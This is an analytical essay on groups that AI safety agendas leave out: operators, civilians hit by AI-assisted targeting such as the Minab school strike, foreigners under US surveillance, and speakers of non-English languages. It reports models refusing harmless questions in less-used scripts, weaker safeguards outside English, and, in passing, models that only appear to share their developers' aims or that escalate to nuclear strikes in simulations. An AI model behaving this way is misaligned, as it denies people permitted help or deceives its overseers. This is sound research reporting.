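Test organisations don't automatically represent the people who use the equipment either. In another report on weapons testing, GAO recommended that test plans include agreements on how testers would keep collecting users' feedback. The Pentagon fully or partly accepted 12 of the report's 13 recommendations. GAO later noted that the rejected recommendation was for the Navy to adopt these agreements.

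### What civilian rules pass on to soldiers

Rules that exempt the armed forces can still affect them. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) compares AI rules in several countries. Cheverton wrote it for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with sponsorship from the AI company PrimerAI. Cheverton found little in the rules that applied directly to defence but concluded that the exemptions were "porous" because civilians and soldiers use much of the same technology.

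Civilian rules can affect the military in three ways. They can change which products companies offer, so an army that buys a general-purpose model gets one shaped by civilian law. Courts can interpret civilian law in ways that affect the armed forces away from the battlefield, for instance by deciding who is liable for an accident. Rules can also make military systems more expensive or risky to develop, for example by limiting the data that allies may share.

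Cheverton treats these effects mainly as a danger to military capability and wants defence officials to take part in civilian debates. But operators could welcome some of the effects. Cheverton recommends that defence organisations adopt civilian technical standards and risk-assessment tools, particularly in fields such as aviation, where military and civilian aircraft share airspace.

How much military operators gain from civilian rules depends on what those rules cover. A rule that made developers measure their systems' mistakes in reading medical scans or road scenes would produce methods that military testers could adapt, while a rule about biological weapons probably wouldn't. A short list of catastrophic risks therefore gives operators less indirect protection than a longer list would.

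### Speed, reliability and blame

The Pentagon's leaders have good reasons to want AI quickly. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," by which he meant that troops are in danger while they wait for better equipment. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* tells every leader to "dismantle barriers" to putting AI in operators' hands. A soldier under attack from drones might well prefer an imperfect defence today to a thoroughly tested one next year.

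But a department can judge a system by its effect on the whole force. If faster targeting saves 100 soldiers and a faulty identification kills eight, the department's leaders may reasonably call the system a success. Soldiers exposed to such errors have more reason than those leaders to care about the error rate, and would want to know it before relying on the system. Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk therefore applies within an army too.

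Operators also have to worry about being blamed for a system's mistakes. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members will be responsible for deciding when to use AI systems. Khlaaf and West warn that faulty recommendations could put the people who follow them at risk of violating the law of war. Senator Schiff's bill would hold a particular commander accountable, which is fair if the commander could have known that the system was unreliable. If nobody measured its failure rate, the commander may be held responsible for a mistake that better testing would have revealed, while whoever skipped the tests goes unnoticed.

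Rejecting a recommendation is risky too. An officer who overrules a correct warning may have to explain afterwards why they trusted their own judgment instead. When there are only seconds to decide, an officer may feel that agreeing with the system is safer for their career, even if they doubt the recommendation.

Senator Kelly's bill would require records of targeting decisions, which could protect operators or make their position worse. A useful record would show what the system recommended, what evidence it displayed, what the operator knew about its error rate and how long the operator had to decide. A record that showed only which officer pressed "approve" would make it easy to blame that officer for everything.

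## Civilians in war zones

People who live beside a target can't ask someone to check a targeting system's answer, as a soldier who distrusts it can. If a missile hits their street, they may never learn whether software helped choose the target. Frontier AI laws do little for them, because of the military exemptions and because a strike that an officer properly reviews falls outside the definition of a catastrophe. Defenders of those laws can reply that a much older body of law already protects civilians in war.

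### How models help to choose targets

The US military calls the steps between finding a target and hitting it the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally each handled part of it, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 streams of data, is now used between the first intelligence and the final reviews. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

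Maven takes in some data from general-purpose large language models such as Claude, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. These models can translate intercepted messages, summarise reports and match names with places, so they can affect a strike long before anyone decides to fire.

Suppose a military holds 50,000 reports about a port city. A model picks out 400 that mention a naval unit and links them to a dozen addresses. The software ranks the addresses by how much losing each one would hurt the unit, and an officer reviews the top of the list. The officer approves every strike but has never seen the other 49,600 reports, one of which may mention that an address is now a clinic.

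In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing target lists. Before the attack on Iran, the attackers used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people can review targets at once and start days ahead, so the average doesn't show how long each review took. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, called the time available for review "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

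### What a ban on autonomous weapons leaves out

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on a fully autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Maven's users know because they approve each target. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore not cover Maven, even if software had sorted all the intelligence, proposed the target and ranked it first.

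According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei said that a US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab had not crossed Anthropic's red line, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". That seems a correct reading of the red line, which requires a person to make the decision but doesn't require that person to have good information or enough time.

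### Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza had already raised the same problem. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man.

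The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It has acknowledged using another system, the Gospel, to help produce targets quickly.

It is therefore well established that both systems exist, but the claims about short reviews and the error rate come from anonymous officers, whose accounts the military disputes. If 10 per cent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. Nobody has published how many of them the military attacked, so the number of deaths can't be calculated from this figure.

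Israel built Lavender and the Gospel for military work, but it also used commercial models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products had risen steeply after October 2023, and that the military used them partly to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

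### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Other counts differ slightly, and Iranian state media put the total at 168.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for choosing targets. The site still had its old military label when it was entered into Maven with other possible targets,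 and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the attack beforehand. Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and the one at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. It isn't clear that a review would have caught the mistake, although such reviews included mapping the civilians in an area and looking for less dangerous ways to strike.

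The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted, and later said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Most of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's investigation comes from anonymous officials, who told reporters it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, and O'Connor found that the Pentagon still hadn't released it by 26 November.

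In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. In the mission's view, American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The State Department dismissed the findings, pointing out that the United States had withdrawn from the council over what it saw as anti-American and antisemitic bias, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

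The accounts also differ about why the building was a target. The Pentagon officials described an old label that nobody had corrected, while the mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there. Both could be true, but settling the matter would probably require the Pentagon's report.

### What part AI played

The Pentagon officials listed over-reliance on AI as one of several failures. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely on software to do something it was never meant to do.

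Former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also told Military Times that AI was not the main problem. He thought the missiles had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given.

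Reports conflict on Claude's role in targeting during the Iran strikes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic said Claude did not draw up lists of targets, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. None of these reports shows that Claude suggested the school.

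Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system picked the school by mistake, or that the strike wouldn't have happened without AI. People mislabeled the site, and planners using paper maps could have relied on the same label. The evidence better supports the claim that AI made it easier for people not to check. It let them prepare many targets quickly, and some assumed the software was doing the checking. Military officials call this habit "The computer said to do this", according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder.

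### Company policies and three black boxes

Sarah Shoker, who gave feedback on OpenAI's military policies while she worked there, thinks civilians shouldn't count on AI companies to refuse to take part in careless targeting. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, which she wrote during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, argues that the companies' military policies are vague and change often because this keeps the companies' options open.

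When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company had a ban on all military use. In 2024, it replaced the ban with language that she thought lacked specifics. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-source models, and OpenAI said the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker couldn't tell what that meant. If a model only turns a commander's speech into digital instructions for the drones, readers of the policy could disagree about whether it is part of a weapon or just transcription.

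OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon ruled out using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, but Shoker expected the company to still allow its models to serve as other components of these weapons. She also criticized Anthropic, arguing that because Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons only on grounds of reliability, he might drop the objection when models improve, without the public having any say in what counts as reliable.

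The essay is the opinion of one former employee, Shoker, who drew only on public reporting. But her account of the wording is easy to check and harder to dispute than her account of the companies' motives. A policy can also be vague because its drafters can't foresee every use.

Shoker thinks civilians in conflict zones are among those who lose the most, because three "black boxes" hide what AI does to them. First, even experts can't fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer. Second, defence and intelligence agencies keep their work secret as a matter of policy. Third, confusion and disinformation on the battlefield make it hard to establish who died and why.

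Outsiders learned some of what happened in Minab despite this secrecy. Commercial satellite images showed the walls, officials talked, and the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews inside and outside Iran. But the victims were more than a hundred children in one building, and reporters are much less likely to spend months on a similar mistake that kills a family of four in an ordinary house. Even after the reporting on Minab, nobody outside the military knows what Maven displayed to the person who approved the target.

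### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law gives civilians some legal protection whatever technology an army uses. The rule of distinction bans attacks on civilians, and the rule of proportionality bans causing them excessive harm. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian.

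Whether an attack breaks these rules depends mainly on what the attackers knew or should have found out beforehand. In its analysis of Minab, Just Security asks how the law protects civilians when the intelligence is wrong. A commander who reasonably believes that a school is a barracks may not have broken the rule on distinction, however many children die. The rule on proportionality doesn't help much either, because a commander who expects no children in the building won't include their deaths in the expected harm.

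The rule about precautions therefore matters most. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong because the school was operating openly and anyone could buy satellite images of it.

AI could make the rule stricter or looser in practice. If software can compare this month's satellite image with one from ten years ago in seconds, a commander will find it hard to say that the comparison wasn't feasible. A commander with 1,000 targets to strike in a day, though, can argue that there was no time to recheck each one. That argument should be weak when the commander's own side chose the date and pace, as it did in Iran, but it's more persuasive when troops are under attack.

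Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has its own policy of reviewing weapons. A Tomahawk missile would easily pass such a review because it hits what its crew aims at. Software that recommends where to aim the missile may never be reviewed, because governments disagree about whether decision-support systems count as weapons or means of warfare. A review before purchase would also be of little use if the supplier replaced the software's model a month later.

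### Who can bring a complaint

The law of war covers the children of Minab far better than any AI law does, but it gives their families very few ways to enforce it. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the UN mission cannot bring criminal cases. The mission's report isn't binding, although prosecutors might use it in a later case. The International Criminal Court can normally act only when a member state's territory or nationals are involved, and neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

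Relatives of some of the 290 people who died when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against all of them, largely because US law bars claims over combat in wartime. A claim against an AI company that supplied a targeting model would be very similar, and the company would probably try the same defence.

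The relatives of the Vincennes victims eventually received money because Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears only cases between countries. The two governments settled in 1996. Families in Minab may have to depend on Iran too, though the UN mission that investigated the strike also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity against their own people.

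Members of Congress have tried to get at least the facts released. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation and several others. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might never begin.

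### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed new rules specifically for autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

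Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 countries had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

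Some observers and former military officers think countries should be ready to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in a forum that doesn't require consensus, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Campaigners got a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and Israel never did. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set strict rules that don't bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

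Even a binding treaty with every country in it might not have affected the strike on Minab, because people approved that target.

### Whether AI researchers should lead arms control

Part of the difficulty is technical, because countries are reluctant to accept limits they can't check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers should therefore take a leading role. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and take nuclear treaties as their model.

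Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable device exists for AI. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an update could change that after the inspector leaves. Researchers are developing methods to work out how neural networks produce their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet good enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

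They also point out that governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI development. Negotiations take years, and the technology may change before they finish. In the meantime, countries could adopt confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust by making military plans more open without limiting any weapon.

This is a good case for getting researchers to work on verification, but it is less clear that they should decide what to control. Fujimoto and Benz concentrate on AI systems that escalate a conflict, models that only appear to share their developers' aims, and a gradual loss of human power. They cite simulations in which language models, playing national leaders, sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes, though the models tested are now well out of date. A nuclear war would kill more civilians than any targeting error, so the priority is defensible.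 But mistaken strikes on schools and houses aren't among their main concerns, and researchers who led the talks might well bring their own short list of concerns.

### Whether AI could reduce civilian deaths

People who want more AI in targeting can point out that armies without it also kill civilians by mistake. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Signs that the Minab site was a school had been visible in satellite images for years, and software can compare images without fatigue. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many it caught or missed.

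Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies what staff already do can make that kind of mistake faster. Lewis was more worried about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

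Greater accuracy might still not reduce deaths. Suppose a staff without AI approves 300 targets a week and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, making six mistakes. With AI, the error rate halves to 1 per cent, but the staff now approves 1,000 targets a week and makes ten mistakes. More civilians die, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. A faster campaign could end the war sooner, as supporters might argue, but US forces and their allies had struck 13,000 targets in Iran after a month, and the fighting was still going on in late November.

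Researchers would need records of individual strikes to settle the argument. The records would have to show whether software proposed or ranked the target, how old the evidence was, how long people spent reviewing it and how many civilians they expected to harm. Researchers would also need a list of the targets that reviewers rejected, and a count of the dead from someone other than the attacker. Shoker recalls that the Obama administration left certain civilians out of its count of deaths from drone strikes.

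Comparing strikes with and without AI could mislead, because commanders might use AI for the easiest targets or the hardest. A fairer test would give past cases to two groups of analysts, one with the software and one without. The cases should include Minab and Kabul, with the names removed, and genuine military targets, since software that rejected every target would otherwise get a perfect score. The Pentagon could run this test in secret and publish only the results.

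## People outside the countries that write the rules

Many people outside the United States and Europe use American AI models, and American agencies can use the same models to study them. An AI safety agenda can leave these people out because a company's promise covers only Americans, because nobody tested the model properly in their language, or because their government had no say in which dangers to work on.

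### Promises that stop at the border

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, one of its two red lines ruled out mass surveillance only inside the United States. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but did not say whether those could include watching a whole foreign population.

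The courts have kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems for now, so OpenAI's wording currently matters more, and its surveillance clauses are also limited to US persons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) at first quoted a clause against "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. After a backlash, the company and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and extended this to personal data that the government buys from companies.

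In US surveillance law, a "US person" is roughly a citizen or permanent resident. A Brazilian student in Ohio on a temporary visa may therefore fall outside the clause, and her family in São Paulo would too.

The contract also requires intelligence work to comply with several American laws, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333. These laws do little to protect foreigners. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, explains that the Fourth Amendment does not limit surveillance of communications abroad, while the other two authorise the government to intercept foreigners' communications there. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also concludes that American agencies can legally conduct mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries.

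Suppose the Pentagon buys the phone location records of everyone in a city and asks a model to pick out people who move like couriers for an armed group. OpenAI's contract forbids this if the city is in Ohio. But the published wording does not clearly forbid it in Pakistan, as long as the Pentagon has a foreign intelligence purpose, such as looking for armed groups.

One other term may help people abroad. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This restriction matters because the NSA intercepts foreign communications on a vast scale, but the Pentagon and OpenAI could lift it by signing one.

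### Whether nationality should matter

The best defence of limiting only domestic surveillance is that a government has far more power over its own people than over foreigners. It can arrest them, tax them and take away their jobs, and it has a motive to spy on opponents who might vote it out. Mass surveillance at home can therefore damage democracy in a way that spying on foreigners usually doesn't. Gathering foreign intelligence is also lawful in the United States, and other large countries do it. A company that refused to help with any of it would probably have few defence contracts.

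States use force abroad that they aren't allowed to use at home. American police can't fire a missile at a suspect's house in Ohio, but American forces fire missiles at suspects abroad, as in the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021. A foreign government can also pass what it learns about people to their own government. American officials gave the Indonesian army lists of communists during the mass killings there in 1965 and 1966.

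The defence is a good reason for stricter limits at home but not for having none abroad. A company could help the Pentagon follow a particular suspect in Pakistan and still refuse to search a whole city's phone records. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes the UN human rights chief's view that international human rights law does not permit indiscriminate mass surveillance, because nobody can judge whether it is necessary and proportionate for each person. Irion has less faith in that law because successive US administrations have sidelined the right to privacy and nobody can enforce it against them.

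At least one company has acted without a nationality test. The Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians, and Microsoft later ended parts of its contract with the military. Privacy International points out that Microsoft never addressed whether any of the callers were American.

A nationality limit is also hard to enforce. OpenAI says it can check that the Pentagon respects its red lines because it runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters. Amodei called this kind of safeguard "safety theatre", partly because a model can't determine whether the data it is analysing is American or foreign. If he is right, OpenAI's filters may fail to protect Americans too. A filter against bulk tracking of anyone would at least not need to identify people's nationality, although it would still have difficulty detecting whether they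 had agreed to share their data.

*Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, mostly praises Anthropic but asks whose law "lawful use" refers to. It urges the company to adopt the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect businesses to look for and address harms linked to their operations. Under that standard, a company would check whether its product had harmed someone before considering where that person was born.

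### Research that is mostly in English

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they do most of this training and testing in English. A promise that covers everyone may therefore protect people less if they speak another language.

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched for the words "safe" and "safety" in the abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading society for language technology. They found nearly 300 papers and discarded 28 per cent as irrelevant. Their yearly counts for the rest add up to 218 papers, of which 49, or about 22 per cent, studied a language other than English.

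Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and it did grow in absolute numbers, from 5 more English-only papers than others in 2020 to 83 more in 2024. But other languages' share of the papers was roughly stable, at about 23 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, while the field grew very quickly.

Many of these 49 papers covered a language only in passing. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. Even Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Half of the English-only papers did not mention which language they covered, as if their results applied to every language.

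The review may understate the imbalance, because Yong and colleagues chose these conferences for their unusual variety of languages. But a survey cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance, with 113 of 144 safety datasets entirely in English.

In 2025, companies' own reports didn't show that they were doing more than academics on multilingual safety, though they may have been. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and attempts to break the safeguards.

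### Whether safeguards weaken

AI safeguards are often weaker in languages with little training data, though how much weaker depends on the model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found this pattern, along with especially few safety tests for African languages. In one of these studies, a model answering in Hausa, which tens of millions of West Africans speak, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

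*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of one open model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but about 9 per cent of its answers to prompts in five other languages were unsafe (35 of 375). Software translated the prompts and graded the answers, so some of the 35 may be grading mistakes.

A larger exercise run by governments found a smaller difference. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that safeguards in other languages "tend to lag slightly behind English" and that the gap varies with the type of harm. People checked the automatic grades in this exercise, which makes it more convincing than the test of the open model.

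English isn't always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from five developers in ten languages, many of them under several settings. Of the 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 failed most often in English. Sixteen of those 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, so they are limited evidence against the usual finding that models are safer in English. OpenAI's models often did worst in less-used languages.

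*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) also found that models gave fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests in Korean than in English. When the researchers removed the elaborate disguises from the requests, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. South Korea has its own AI companies and a government safety institute that helped with this study, so the Korean results may be a poor guide to results in Hausa.

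People can also lose out when a model refuses too much. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. Some models missed unsafe answers, while others refused harmless questions in less-used scripts. Someone who asks about medicine in one of those scripts might be refused an answer that the model would give in English.

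The evidence shows that testing a model in English is a poor substitute for testing it in the language people will use, though not that every model is more dangerous outside English. Institutions often adopt models without testing them in that language. According to *LSR* (2026), this is happening with frontier models used for health, legal and government purposes in Nigeria and Ghana. California's SB 53 wouldn't prevent it, because the law lets developers choose their own tests, including the language.

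### Protection from attackers and protection for speakers

The big developers acknowledge the gap. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that safety training rarely happens outside English and that most multilingual tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

The Forum is mainly concerned with attackers. Someone planning a biological or cyber attack may not write in English, and may have access to technical knowledge that exists only in another language. The Forum suggests testing fully in some languages and giving the rest a minimum level of protection. It would choose the languages for full testing partly by how many people speak them and partly by where dangerous groups operate.

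This would help people who never speak those languages, because a pandemic could still reach San Francisco if the person who started it got help from an AI in Hausa. The Forum also points out that existing multilingual tests concentrate on hate speech, toxic language and child safety, and rarely cover weapons. Researchers outside the companies gave everyday harms more attention than catastrophes in multilingual testing, so the Forum has a reasonable case for working on weapons.

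A test for help with weapons wouldn't catch a model that recommends a poisonous product to a family. If companies rank languages by the threat from their speakers, they could also take too long to protect speakers of a widely spoken language with few known attackers.

Translating an English test doesn't solve this, since some harms have no English equivalent. In parts of South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for Asian people who seem to have taken on Western values, and a filter built on English examples would probably miss the insult. Local testers can find such problems. Singapore organised an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

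Local conditions affect catastrophic risks too. The Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere could give an attacker real help. To address even the risks on its own short list, a developer would therefore need advice from people in such countries.

### Who takes part in choosing priorities

CSIS found that few people outside the countries that write frontier AI rules have had much say in them so far. The governments' multilingual exercise was more open than most. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The test included Telugu, a major Indian language, but India did not take part. Neither did any Latin American country, and Kenya was the only African participant.

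The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, the month India hosted an international AI summit, recognised the need for stronger multilingual abilities and for tests that suit neglected languages and cultures. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had centred on severe risks, so the change of host may have helped put language on the agenda. Companies also had a commercial reason to agree, because they want customers in India. Recognising a need is a weak promise, and in July the Forum still described most languages as largely absent from safety tests.

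The United Nations gives smaller countries a more regular way to take part. The 2025 resolution that created its scientific panel on AI also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can raise problems that no developer has listed. Both are limited to civilian AI, so a government worried about American military surveillance of its citizens would have to raise that elsewhere. The dialogue also cannot require a company in San Francisco to test its model in languages such as Hausa.

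China wants the UN to have a larger role in governing AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the UN and treats unequal access to AI as a problem alongside misuse and loss of control. It also criticises countries that seek an advantage through export controls, which China has an obvious interest in opposing. Although the paper calls for wider representation, most of its contributors came from Chinese institutions, with a few from Europe, Brazil, Russia and Sri Lanka and none from institutions in India or sub-Saharan Africa.

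Some writers outside the United States distrust the developers' agenda altogether. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that companies compared AI to nuclear weapons partly to gain control over regulation. If only a few laboratories can handle a technology safely, competitors have to stay out. The paper presents no evidence that the companies intended this. But a government that suspects the short list of risks protects American companies has less reason to adopt it, even where the dangers are real.

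### A list of risks made in India

*ASTRA* gives some idea of what an agenda might contain if people elsewhere drew it up. In it, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) set out to classify AI risks in India, especially in public digital systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity scheme. Most of them work at Ashoka University, near Delhi. The EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, funded the work.

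Aggarwal and colleagues started from cases, rather than from dangerous capabilities as company frameworks do. They gathered research and news reports about AI in India, chose the fields where risks came up most often, and listed the cases in each. They counted a case as a safety risk if a new version of the AI system could conceivably remove the problem. They then grouped similar cases into categories and noted when each risk arose, who was responsible and whether anyone intended it. Finally, they merged the results from all the fields into one list.

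The list has 37 classes of risk. One is caste bias, as when a lender trains its software on the credit histories of upper-caste city dwellers and the software treats their habits as the sign of a trustworthy borrower. Others include speech software that misunderstands children from tribal communities, debt-collection chatbots that threaten borrowers, and tablets too old to run a school's learning app. If a school takes attendance by face recognition, a lost internet connection can cause a government database to show the school as closed.

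Aggarwal and colleagues also count a missed benefit as a harm. If a farming app helps large landowners but doesn't work for smallholders with poor connectivity, they would treat that as a risk, even though no threshold based on deaths or property damage would capture it.

The table compares ASTRA with the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues examined.

| | Company frameworks | ASTRA |
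|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Capabilities that could cause severe harm | Cases and scenarios from India |
| Discrimination | Two of twelve list it | Separate classes for caste, religion, gender, language, disability and location |
| Biological weapons | Eleven of twelve list biological or chemical weapons | An example in one class, on dangerous capabilities |
| Loss of control | Nine of twelve list it or a closely related danger | Left out as speculative |
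| When someone must act | At a threshold the company sets | No thresholds yet |

Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately left out existential and catastrophic risks. They accept that a superintelligent system escaping human control deserves study, but consider it speculative given how India uses AI today. They also exclude a long-term decline in human thinking and economy-wide job losses, although the list includes threatened IT jobs.

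ASTRA almost inevitably omits disasters such as an engineered pandemic, because its search for reported cases will rarely find one that hasn't happened yet. But such a pandemic would be at least as bad for India as for California. A country that used ASTRA as its only agenda would be relying on foreign companies to prevent the worst outcomes.

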